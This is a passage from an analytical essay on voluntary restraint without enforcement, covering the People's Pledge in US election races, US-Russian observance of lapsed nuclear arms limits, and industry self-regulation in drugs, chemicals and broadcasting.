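Even with the pledge, this was the most expensive Senate race the country had seen, and the candidates spent about $82 million between them. Their spending lowered the share that came from outside groups, but it explains only a small part of the difference between Massachusetts and the other three states. Outside groups spent about $8 million in Massachusetts and an average of $45 million in each of the others. If Brown and Warren had spent half as much, the outside share would still have been only 16%.

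The pledge may also have increased the candidates' own spending. Supporters who would have given to an outside group could pay for television advertising only by giving to the campaign. Campaigns must disclose their donors and can accept only limited amounts from each, so moving money from outside groups to campaigns matters even if total spending stays the same. According to Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* (2013), donors who gave Brown or Warren less than $200 contributed $23.5 million, nearly three times what outside groups spent.

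Common Cause also found that 36% of television advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, compared with an average of 84% in the other three states. Part of the difference is due to outside groups, because 97% of their advertisements in those three states were negative. But unless these groups paid for nearly four-fifths of all the advertisements there, the candidates' own advertisements must also have been more negative than those in Massachusetts. Brown and Warren may have attacked each other less because no outside groups were provoking them, or they may have been milder campaigners to begin with.

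The four races that Common Cause chose to compare are a poor guide to how much a pact would reduce outside spending in a typical race. Brown and Warren signed because they could manage without outside help and had reasons to want it gone, so their race would probably have differed from the others even without a pact. Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin were also battleground states in that year's presidential election, while Massachusetts was not.

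The timing is better evidence of the pledge's effect. Outside groups spent over $4.6 million on advertisements before the pledge, then almost stopped at the stage of an election when they usually spend more. Miller (2013) reported in *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending* that they ran no television advertisements after the signing. It is hard to think of anything besides the pledge that would have made groups on both sides stop at the same time.

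### Rhode Island's primary for governor

Three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island made a similar pact in April 2014. The previous August, supporters of Gina Raimondo, the state treasurer, had formed a super PAC called American LeadHERship. A Texas couple gave it $100,000, a hundred times the state limit on an individual's donations to a candidate. Angel Taveras, the mayor of Providence, used this to press for a pact, and Raimondo and Clay Pell, a former Obama administration official, eventually signed it with him.

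According to *Rolling Back the Tide* (Crowther, 2014), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, the only known violation by the day before the primary was a $1,200 newspaper advertisement in which a police union attacked Taveras. Both of Taveras's rivals agreed to give to charity. Spending on the whole race came to about $12 million.

Outside groups spent more on activities that the pact allowed. American LeadHERship, a super PAC, spent $75,000 on direct mail for Raimondo. A public employees' union spent $100,000 to produce a video, which it posted on YouTube without paying to promote it. Together these sums were only about 1.5% of all spending. Crowther credits the pact with blocking the heavy television advertising that was expected, but that report has no comparison race, so we don't know how much the groups would otherwise have spent. The super PAC's choice of direct mail does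 suggest that it took the pact seriously.

A pact among more than two candidates is harder to design because an attack on one may help all the others. Crowther gives the Rhode Island penalty as half the cost of the advertising. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* describes it as the full cost, shared equally if two candidates benefited. The two versions give the same penalty for the attack on Taveras, but differ if an advertisement helps only one candidate.

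Five Democrats who ran for a Massachusetts House seat in 2013 chose a weaker rule. If a group had endorsed one of them and then attacked another, the endorsed candidate paid a penalty. If the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates it hadn't attacked only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours. Sitaraman points out that a group could therefore help its favourite by attacking her rivals without ever endorsing her, and she would face almost no penalty.

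### Who gains from a pact

Suppose two candidates, Lopez and Smith, each expect to raise $20 million, and outside groups would add $5 million for Lopez and $10 million for Smith. Lopez would like a pact that keeps the groups out, but Smith would lose a $5 million advantage. If all that matters is who spends more, a pact that helps one of them must hurt the other.

Rival candidates may still both sign a pact if each thinks the groups backing the other have more money, though at most one of them can be right. Sitaraman suggests that this happened in 2012. Brown, a Republican in a mostly Democratic state, expected liberal groups to target him, while Warren, a fierce critic of Wall Street, expected its money to be used against her.

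Both candidates can also gain from a pact in ways that don't depend on who spends more. Warren was new to politics and wanted to introduce herself before others attacked her. Brown wanted to seem moderate, which would have been harder with Karl Rove's groups advertising for him. Each could control what voters heard from their own side. Their consultants also gained, because consultants make much of their money by placing a campaign's advertisements.

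When Kerry left the Senate in 2013, the Democrats Edward Markey and Stephen Lynch signed a pact for the primary that also covered direct mail. Markey won and immediately challenged his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, to sign one too. Gomez replied that the only pledge he would take was the one he had taken as a naval officer to defend the Constitution. According to GBH, he also had only about $500,000 as of April 10, compared with Markey's $4.6 million, and the election was on June 25. Unlimited money from outside groups was his best hope of catching up. Outside groups did spend heavily, according to *Mass. Senate race* (2013) in The Christian Science Monitor.

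Brown lost to Warren in 2012, then ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014. That February he was still telling students at Cornell University how well the People's Pledge had worked, according to HuffPost's *Scott Brown Touted His 'People's Pledge'*. But he declined when his new opponent, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, offered him the same deal. By then Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group and the biggest outside spender in the race, had spent some $700,000 against Shaheen. When Brown favoured a pact in the race against Warren, outside groups had been spending more against him than against her.

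Candidates from both parties made and refused offers that year. In Kentucky, the Democrat Alison Lundergan Grimes challenged Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, to a pact, and his spokeswoman accused her of bartering away First Amendment rights. In Alaska, the Republican Dan Sullivan sent a proposed pledge to Senator Mark Begich, a Democrat, whose campaign called it a ploy and noted that Sullivan supported *Citizens United*. Such an offer can help the candidate who makes it even if the opponent refuses, because that candidate can then complain about every outside advertisement that follows.

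Among the candidates who refused a pact, Gomez, Brown and Begich lost and McConnell won. These results don't show that voters punish refusal, since candidates who are short of money or behind in the polls have more reason to refuse.

Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) reports that candidates proposed the pledge in 18 races that year, up from two in 2012, and that it has an almost perfect record when both sides sign. Rival candidates rarely both sign, however. By 2015, Brown and Warren were still the only general-election candidates for Congress to have agreed to one, according to Wachob's *The People's Pledge Gimmick*. The few candidates who signed wanted a pact, so their high success rate is weak evidence of whether others would keep one if voters or donors pressed them into it.

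### Whether pacts silence outside groups

Wachob, whose paper the Institute for Free Speech published, objects that candidates who sign the pledge are trying to monopolise speech about themselves. He argues that voters learn from political advertising and that independent groups can challenge what candidates say. Miller reports a related concern among some analysts, who think outside money helps underdogs compete with incumbents.

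The Massachusetts race offers some support for this. In the spring of 2012, Warren's unsubstantiated claims of Cherokee heritage dominated the news for more than a month, but by August nobody had made an ad about them. A Republican strategist told Bierman that conservative groups would have "pulverized her" over the claims. Voters could still read about them, and Brown was free to advertise about them, but the pledge had protected Warren from some scrutiny.

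Sitaraman replies that nobody has prevented the groups from speaking. *Citizens United* protects them from the government, and the candidates' agreement leaves them free to advertise if they think it is worth the penalty to the candidate they prefer. This is a good answer with respect to the penalty. Because the candidate pays it, the pledge should do little to deter a group that cares more about an issue than about who wins.

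But Brown and Warren also wrote to television and radio stations, asking them to refuse all outside advertisements about the race. If every station had agreed, even a group willing to hurt its own candidate could not have aired its advertisements. Sitaraman's reply is much weaker against this part of the plan, though the stations' compliance was also voluntary.

Wachob's other objection is that opponents can abuse the penalty. A group might pretend to support a candidate by praising her for something unpopular, so that she loses votes and has to pay the penalty. In 2008 a gay rights organisation in Arizona sent out an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate to anger his supporters, and his opponent received extra money under the state's public financing rules at the time. In the People's Pledge, the candidates agreed only to work together to deal with such sham advertisements.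 A higher penalty would discourage real supporters more, but it would also make this trick more damaging.

### New attempts in 2026

Some Democrats tried to revive the pledge for their 2026 primaries. In New York, Brad Lander challenged Representative Dan Goldman to sign a version with a penalty of 50% for advertising by registered political action committees and 75% for groups that hide their donors. Goldman offered instead to stop all negative messaging and publicly denounce super PAC spending. The American Prospect (2026) noted that his offer would have put none of his campaign's money at risk.

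A candidate who refuses outside help unilaterally can do little to prevent it. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, had sworn off super PAC funding, but in July a super PAC called American Priorities said it would spend money to help him (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Abdul El-Sayed has refused super PAC funding*, 2026). He had no obligation to donate to charity if it did. His opponent, Haley Stevens, welcomed super PAC support and had already benefited from at least $10 million of it.

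Markey, who had signed the pact with Lynch in 2013, lobbied the Democratic Party to keep super PACs out of its primaries. In his 2026 primary, a super PAC attacked his challenger, Seth Moulton, and Markey declined to denounce its advertisements, according to the Washington Examiner's *A Democratic senator wanted to ban super PACs in primaries*. Markey had no pact with Moulton. Moulton's outside supporters had spent at least $5.4 million and Markey's $2.2 million, according to Sludge (2026).

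On November 23, 2026, the Democratic National Committee announced that candidates in its 2028 presidential primaries must sign a pledge to disavow any super PAC, or group with undisclosed donors, that pays for ads supporting them or attacking a Democratic rival. Candidates who don't sign the pledge or don't keep it can't take part in the party's debates, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*.

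Unlike Brown and Warren's agreement, this one has the party's authority behind it, and candidates can't wait for a rival to sign first. But the party requires only that they disavow the advertisements. That is as easy to do when a group spends $10 million as when it spends $10,000, while under the People's Pledge the penalty grows with every advertisement. The rule also leaves groups free to pay for canvassing and other work. A Democratic operative who has worked for super PACs told Greenwood there was "not a chance" that the rule would remove them from the primary altogether.

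## Nuclear limits observed after their treaties lapsed

Brown and Warren could expect voters to punish whoever broke their pact, but nobody can punish the United States or Russia in that way. No court can fine a nuclear power for deploying too many missiles, and a government that catches its rival cheating on a treaty can only complain, withdraw or build more weapons. Arms control treaties are legally binding, but they were never enforceable limits in the sense used here. When one expires, no penalty is removed, but the parties lose a legal duty and usually the right to inspect each other.

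Restraint between these two countries is still a strong test, because they are military rivals and each has long feared that the other would gain a decisive lead. Each can watch the other's missile bases from space, but cannot see everything. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts eight agreements since 1972 that limited their strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which they threaten each other's territory. The two countries have kept to the limits of three of these agreements, at least for a while, without a treaty in force.

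### SALT I and SALT II

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Either side could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled older ones. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

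The agreement expired on October 3, 1977, while the two governments were still negotiating a successor. Shortly before, the United States had announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and the Soviet Union had made a matching statement. Both kept these pledges. The Soviet Union gave up more, because it was still building missile submarines and had to retire older launchers as it added new ones, while the United States had no plans to add launchers in those years. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides kept fitting several to each missile, so the number of warheads rose while the number of launchers stayed roughly level.

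Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and it never voted.

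Ronald Reagan had attacked SALT II as a candidate, but in 1982 he said that his government would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an old submarine dismantled because a new one would have taken the United States over one of the limits. The Soviet Union complied less fully. It kept about 2,500 launchers and bombers and never cut them to 2,250, though it would have had to do so only if the treaty had taken effect.

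In May 1986 Reagan announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions. He accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including deploying a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials replied that the missile was a modernised version of an old one. That November, the US Air Force equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, putting the United States just over the treaty's limit of 1,320.

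Restraint ended because the administration no longer believed that the Soviet Union was reciprocating, and it had never liked the treaty. SALT II would also have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so nobody could still argue that the United States was observing it until ratification. One more bomber made almost no military difference when the United States already had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, and American satellites worked at least as well as they had in 1977.

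The Soviet Union responded in December 1986 by saying that it would keep to the limits for the time being, rather than by starting its own build-up. In 1991 the two countries signed START I, which cut their arsenals. Russia also held back in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union had said that such a withdrawal would be a reason to leave START I, but Russia stayed in, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out. Neither reaction looks like a grim trigger, the strategy of permanently ending cooperation once the other side defects.

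### New START and its suspension

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers at 800, which kept either side from holding many empty launchers it could quickly fill. The table compares the first two limits with the last figures each government published and independent estimates of how many warheads each had on its missiles in early 2026.

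| | Treaty limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads, last official count | 1,550 | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) |
| Deployed missiles and bombers, last official count | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Estimated warheads on missiles, early 2026 | | 1,370 | 1,596 |

Russia's last count was one warhead below the limit, so the limit was probably constraining Russia. The United States was closer to the limit on missiles and bombers.

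The United States and Russia had stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and ended its data exchanges. The United States withheld its own data in response. Putin said Russia would resume the exchanges only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), he later clarified that Russia would still observe the treaty's central limits.

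In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia had probably stayed near the warhead limit for much of the previous year and might at times have gone slightly over it. The department also had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Russia may therefore have slightly exceeded the limit it had promised to observe, but it did not use the end of inspections to build up its forces significantly.

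### An offer without an answer

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

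On February 11 Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that Russia had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to do so. The pledge was conditional, much like those of 1977, but this time only Russia had made one.

The American position hardened after New START expired. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the Russian offer and called the treaty a "bad deal", according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. American officials whom Schneider (2026) quotes in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* argued that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty, so the United States would have been binding itself unilaterally. That is a fair complaint about inspections, but it doesn't quite fit the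 offer, because Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the limits. The United States could have stopped as soon as it thought Russia had exceeded them, though it would have had difficulty finding out whether Russia had.

The offer may also have suited Russia better. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, while Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, so the United States could probably load more in a long competition. But Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that Russia might quickly pull ahead if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports her view that facing a rapid Russian build-up while China's arsenal is also growing would harm American security.

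### Ten months without a treaty

Neither government appears to have announced, by the start of December 2026, that it had exceeded the old limits. On August 21, Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained in an interview that the Americans were ready to exceed them "at any moment" (Interfax, *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации*), which suggests he did not think they had already done so. In the spring, Kristensen and colleagues had judged that Russia also seemed to be below the limits.

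Their estimates are too imprecise for such a judgement to settle much. They estimate that Russia had 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596 before counting any bombers. That is already 3% above the limit, but an outside estimate could easily be wrong by that much. The American total of about 1,370 leaves more room for error, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the second Trump administration had so far kept within the limits.

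Diplomacy has added little. Putin said on October 1 that Russia was ready to resume talks on strategic weapons, but on October 20 Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Moscow had received no reply to its proposals and that there was no bilateral dialogue. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

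American party committees took about three months to spend several times their old caps. The nuclear powers look far more restrained, but they also need much longer to add weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each country could add. The times in the table combine its estimates with those of Kristensen and colleagues.

| | Time needed | United States could add | Russia could add |
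|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Hours to weeks | Hundreds | Hundreds |
| Submarines | Months | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Land-based missiles | Up to several years | About 400 | About 400 |

The estimate for American submarines is realistic. The navy could add 800 to 900 warheads by filling every missile, but a crew could then no longer choose to fire a missile carrying only a few.

New START hardly limited the quickest of these options, loading nuclear weapons onto bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, so either country could have armed its whole bomber fleet without reaching the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The United States put its bomber weapons into storage in the early 1990s, and loading them again would expose them to accidents and terrorist attacks. Both countries have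 kept their bombers unarmed for decades under almost no treaty limit, mainly because they would gain so little by arming them.

Missiles are a harder test of restraint, but ten months is a short time to refit them. Russia's new heavy land-based missile, Sarmat, is also more than eight years behind schedule. Its American counterpart, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*. Some apparent restraint may therefore be due to a shortage of money and working factories.

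The two countries' plans may also keep them within the old limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both designed their replacement programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Adding more warheads would require money and dockyard time that those plans don't include. However, some of the plans leave room for growth. Russia is replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carry up to three, which could eventually add several hundred warheads.

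### What each side can see

Satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but they cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. New START therefore let inspectors choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, which each carry one warhead and were covered to hide their design. The United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Before the suspension, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

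The State Department's finding on 2024 relied on satellites and other intelligence, which could rule out a large build-up but not a small one. This may be good enough for deterrence, because an extra 50 warheads would matter little to a country that already faces about 1,550. Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game, but with strategic missiles, the breaches that are hardest to detect also bring the least advantage. A breach large enough to matter takes months or years, so the other side would probably notice before it was complete and could start loading its own reserve warheads.

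Whether restraint lasts depends on how long each side trusts its estimates of the other's forces. In June 2010, six months after START I and its inspections had expired, General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned Congress that without a new treaty the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing". The two countries went 14 months without inspections then, but they spent most of that time negotiating or ratifying New START, and a looser treaty from 2002 was still in force. They have now gone more than six years without inspections. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in estimates of Russia's forces to keep falling. American planners who can't rule out 1,800 Russian warheads may prepare for that many, and Russia would then see real American preparations.

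The Federation of American Scientists suggests the two countries could agree to make their launchers easier for each other's satellites to see. This would avoid sending inspectors onto hostile territory, which neither government is likely to accept soon. It would help verify a limit on launchers much more than a limit on warheads.

### A third rival

China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and that China now has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued that limits agreed in 2010 were no longer relevant when another nuclear power was expanding so fast. A country that must deter two rivals at once may want more than 1,550 warheads, whatever Russia does.

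The Russian pledge can't solve that problem. If the United States adds warheads to deter China, Russia will count them as a threat to itself, and the United States will no longer meet Russia's condition for restraint. The United States would then have ended the arrangement without meaning to punish or outbuild Russia.

The size of the problem is disputed. China has 620 warheads, compared with usable stockpiles of about 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia, and Chinese officials say those two countries must cut theirs first. China refused to join negotiations the day after New START expired, though it also urged the United States to accept the Russian offer. Trump said in January 2026 that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Gottemoeller treats China as a reason to keep the limits with Russia, since they would spare the United States from answering two build-ups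 at once. Her argument is persuasive for the next few years, while China's arsenal is still much smaller, but it will weaken as China fills more silos.

### Domestic politics

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and winning them can be expensive. To get New START approved, the Obama administration raised its planned spending on the nuclear weapons complex to $85 billion over five years. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Jon Kyl, the Republican who had led the demand for more spending, voted against it.

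A president can observe an informal limit without asking the Senate, as Reagan did when he kept to a treaty it had never approved, and can drop the limit without asking anyone. Pressure to exceed New START's limits had been growing before it expired. In 2023 a bipartisan commission recommended preparing to deploy more warheads, and the following year a Biden official said that the country might need to do so in the coming years. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee argued that unenforceable agreements do nothing for American security. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to begin reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with New START. Democrats in both chambers have introduced resolutions against a larger deployed arsenal, but these would not stop the president from expanding it.

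In Russia, the decision rests largely with Putin, who has tied arms control to the war in Ukraine. Ryabkov said in August that Russia would consider new strategic talks only as part of a wider repair of relations. Russia had already ended the data exchanges in 2023 and kept inspections from resuming because of this link, even though it had no obvious new military use for more strategic warheads. By refusing inspections while keeping to the limits, Putin could pressure the United States without starting an expensive arms race. His offer to observe the limits for a year expires in February 2027, when he is due to consider whether to continue.

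### Nuclear tests and intermediate-range missiles

Nuclear testing has stayed rare without a comprehensive ban in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 never took effect, because the United States, China and several other states whose approval it requires have not ratified it. Yet no country except North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion since the 1990s. Seismographs around the world pick up all but very small underground explosions, so a country can't get far ahead by testing in secret. The United States also has data from more than 1,000 past tests and China from fewer than 50, so if American tests led China to resume, China would probably learn more.

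This moratorium is under strain too. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the head of its Arctic test site said a year later that the site was fully ready. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. His nominee to command American nuclear forces said Trump probably didn't mean nuclear explosions, but Russia's defence minister recommended starting preparations for full-scale tests immediately. Russia had earlier promised not to test unless the United States did. As with warheads, suspicion centres on small breaches. In 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting very small tests with a method that muffles the seismic signal.

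Restraint over intermediate-range missiles failed more completely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing both the alleged Russian violation and China, which had many such missiles and had never been a party. Russia then said that it would not deploy these missiles in any region unless the United States did so there first. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

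Russia announced the end of its moratorium in August 2025, blaming American deployments in Europe and Asia. It had already fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine in November 2024, in what Putin called a test in combat conditions. Debris found in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had also used the 9M729 missile against Ukraine, and reports of its use went back to 2022.

The United States and Russia had never agreed on whether Russia was complying, so the American government saw little restraint to reciprocate. Russia also had an immediate use for the missiles, which it could fire at Ukraine with conventional warheads. Extra warheads on its strategic missiles would not have helped it win the war.

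## Industry promises and the threat of new regulation

Congress can bind every company in an American industry, whereas no legislature can bind both the United States and Russia. Companies may therefore restrain themselves in the hope that lawmakers will decide a new law is unnecessary. This threat of regulation can substitute for regulation even after a court strikes down an old rule, as long as a valid new one is possible. Restraint should then weaken if the threat recedes.

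### Why each company would rather let others hold back

Suppose ten drug companies could each make an extra $10 million by raising prices sharply. If all of them do, there is a 50% chance that Congress will impose price controls, which would cost each company $100 million. Each company that holds back lowers this chance by 4 percentage points. If all ten hold back, each gives up $10 million and reduces its expected loss by $40 million. But a company deciding for itself gives up $10 million to reduce its expected loss by only $4 million, so it does better to raise prices even if the other nine hold back.

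If there were only two companies and each could lower the chance of price controls by 20 percentage points, holding back would be worthwhile even for one acting alone. The threat must also be serious. If the chance of price controls were only 5%, removing it would save each company $5 million, which is less than the cost of holding back.

The American credit card industry roughly fits this reasoning. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) describes research by Stango, who found that larger card issuers were more likely to cut their interest rates after lawmakers threatened to cap them. When an issuer announced a cut, both its own share price and its competitors' rose. Investors may have thought that one company's restraint would protect the whole industry from the cap.

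### Drug prices and the Clinton health reform

In 1990 the drug company Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation. No other major company joined it at first. Bill Clinton won the 1992 election after promising health reform, and leaks in the spring of 1993 suggested that his task force favoured price controls. Drug company shares fell by over 40% relative to the market in the year the plan took shape. By March 1993 nine companies had made pledges like Merck's, and another twelve followed during the year.

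To go beyond its members' separate promises, the industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law. The exemption would have let it hold members' price increases to the rate of inflation, with independent audits and a policy for dealing with members that broke the agreement. The department refused on October 1, 1993.

Ellison and Wolfram looked for signs that companies had coordinated anyway. They collected the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs from 1989 to 1996 and calculated how much each price changed over six-month periods. Between April and October 1993, while the Justice Department was considering the request, 82 of the 162 price changes were between 4.15% and 4.25%. No earlier period had more than one or two changes of 4.2%.

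The figure is odd because consumer prices had been rising by less than 4% a year since 1991. Ellison and Wolfram found only one relevant number that matched it, the rise in producer prices for drugs during 1992, which the association's president had cited in a speech that March. If the companies used this number as their focal point, they were measuring their restraint against their own recent price rises, and the limit was looser than their pledges implied.

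Ellison and Wolfram tested whether politics explained the pattern by comparing companies according to how much regulation threatened them. Companies that sold more drugs for the elderly were more exposed, because the government could control prices through Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. These companies were more likely to choose a 4.2% increase, although the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. In the same months of 1992, they had been more likely to raise prices by more than 4.2%. Companies with longer-lasting patents also had more to lose from future regulation, but they were not clearly more likely to choose 4.2%.

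List prices are public, while the prices that hospitals and pharmacies pay depend on private discounts. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on what buyers paid for antibiotics, and found much weaker signs of coordination in those prices. Price changes varied least in the six months to October 1993, but they had varied almost as little in the previous six months. The companies may have cared mainly about prices that politicians could look up, or they may have found it hard to apply one limit to thousands of negotiated sales.

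Support for the reform peaked in October 1993, and Congress abandoned it in September 1994. The trade association had proposed that the price limit end if the reform passed, but had not specified what would happen if it failed. Under the simplest version of the theory, companies should then have raised prices faster. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies did. The average price paid for antibiotics fell slightly in each of the five six-month periods from October 1993 to April 1996.

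This weakens the theory but does not refute it. Other market changes, such as harder bargaining by large buyers, may have kept prices down, and antibiotics face competition from generic drugs. No later cluster was as dense as the one at 4.2%, so the companies seem to have stopped coordinating even though prices didn't jump. An earlier version of the study, Ellison and Wolfram's *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer-lasting patents and growing political donations slowed their price rises more than competitors did in both 1992 and 1994. In 1993 the companies were hard to tell apart, perhaps because most had made pledges.

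More recently, the American government has turned the threat into an explicit bargain. According to ICLE, a think tank that opposes the policy, the government opened an investigation into drug imports in April 2025 and later moved towards offering companies relief from tariffs if they agreed to tie their American prices to lower foreign ones.

### Responsible Care

Outsiders could at least partly check what drug companies promised. American chemical manufacturers made much vaguer promises in 1989, when their trade association created the Responsible Care programme. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

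Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on how much pollution a company could emit. Each member chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

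In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took Environmental Protection Agency figures on each facility's releases of toxic chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

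Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies that did not, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler comparisons, members improved significantly more slowly, but this gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies or facilities. The evidence that membership made companies worse is therefore weak, and there is even less evidence that it made them better.

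Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. A company could also have joined for protection, since membership made it look responsible even if it spent nothing on cleaner equipment.

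Another possible explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly in the early years, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study also covered toxic releases but not worker safety or accidents, where the codes might have done more. Still, reducing pollution was a main purpose of the programme, and King and Lenox had unusually good data for judging it.

Responsible Care differs from the association of American nuclear power operators, which a study by Joseph Rees credits with making reactors safer. That association inspected its members and twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. Nuclear operators also competed less with one another than chemical companies did, so safety spending put them at less of a disadvantage.

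In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a chemical industry representative replied that the industry had since replaced its old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules that outsiders would verify. King's later research supports this kind of change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside inspectors.

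### When companies follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, but also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

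The second finding seems to count against relying on threats. A manager who volunteers to appease a regulator may do only enough to satisfy it, much as the drug companies concentrated on list prices. However, a facility that volunteers without being threatened may already have intended to improve. The sanctions also targeted individual facilities, whereas the drug companies feared a law binding the whole industry, so the two kinds of threat might have different effects.

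Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to keep their commitments. Self-policing is therefore least effective at the facilities where regulators most need it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### The broadcasters' codes

American broadcasters have tried voluntary restraint with and without a serious threat of regulation. The first attempt came after the government lost its power to enforce a limit. During the 1920s the Commerce Department assigned each radio station a wavelength and hours of operation. In July 1926, after a court ruling against the department, the Attorney General concluded that it had no authority to make these assignments. Stations moved to better wavelengths and interfered with one another's signals. By December another 102 stations had opened.

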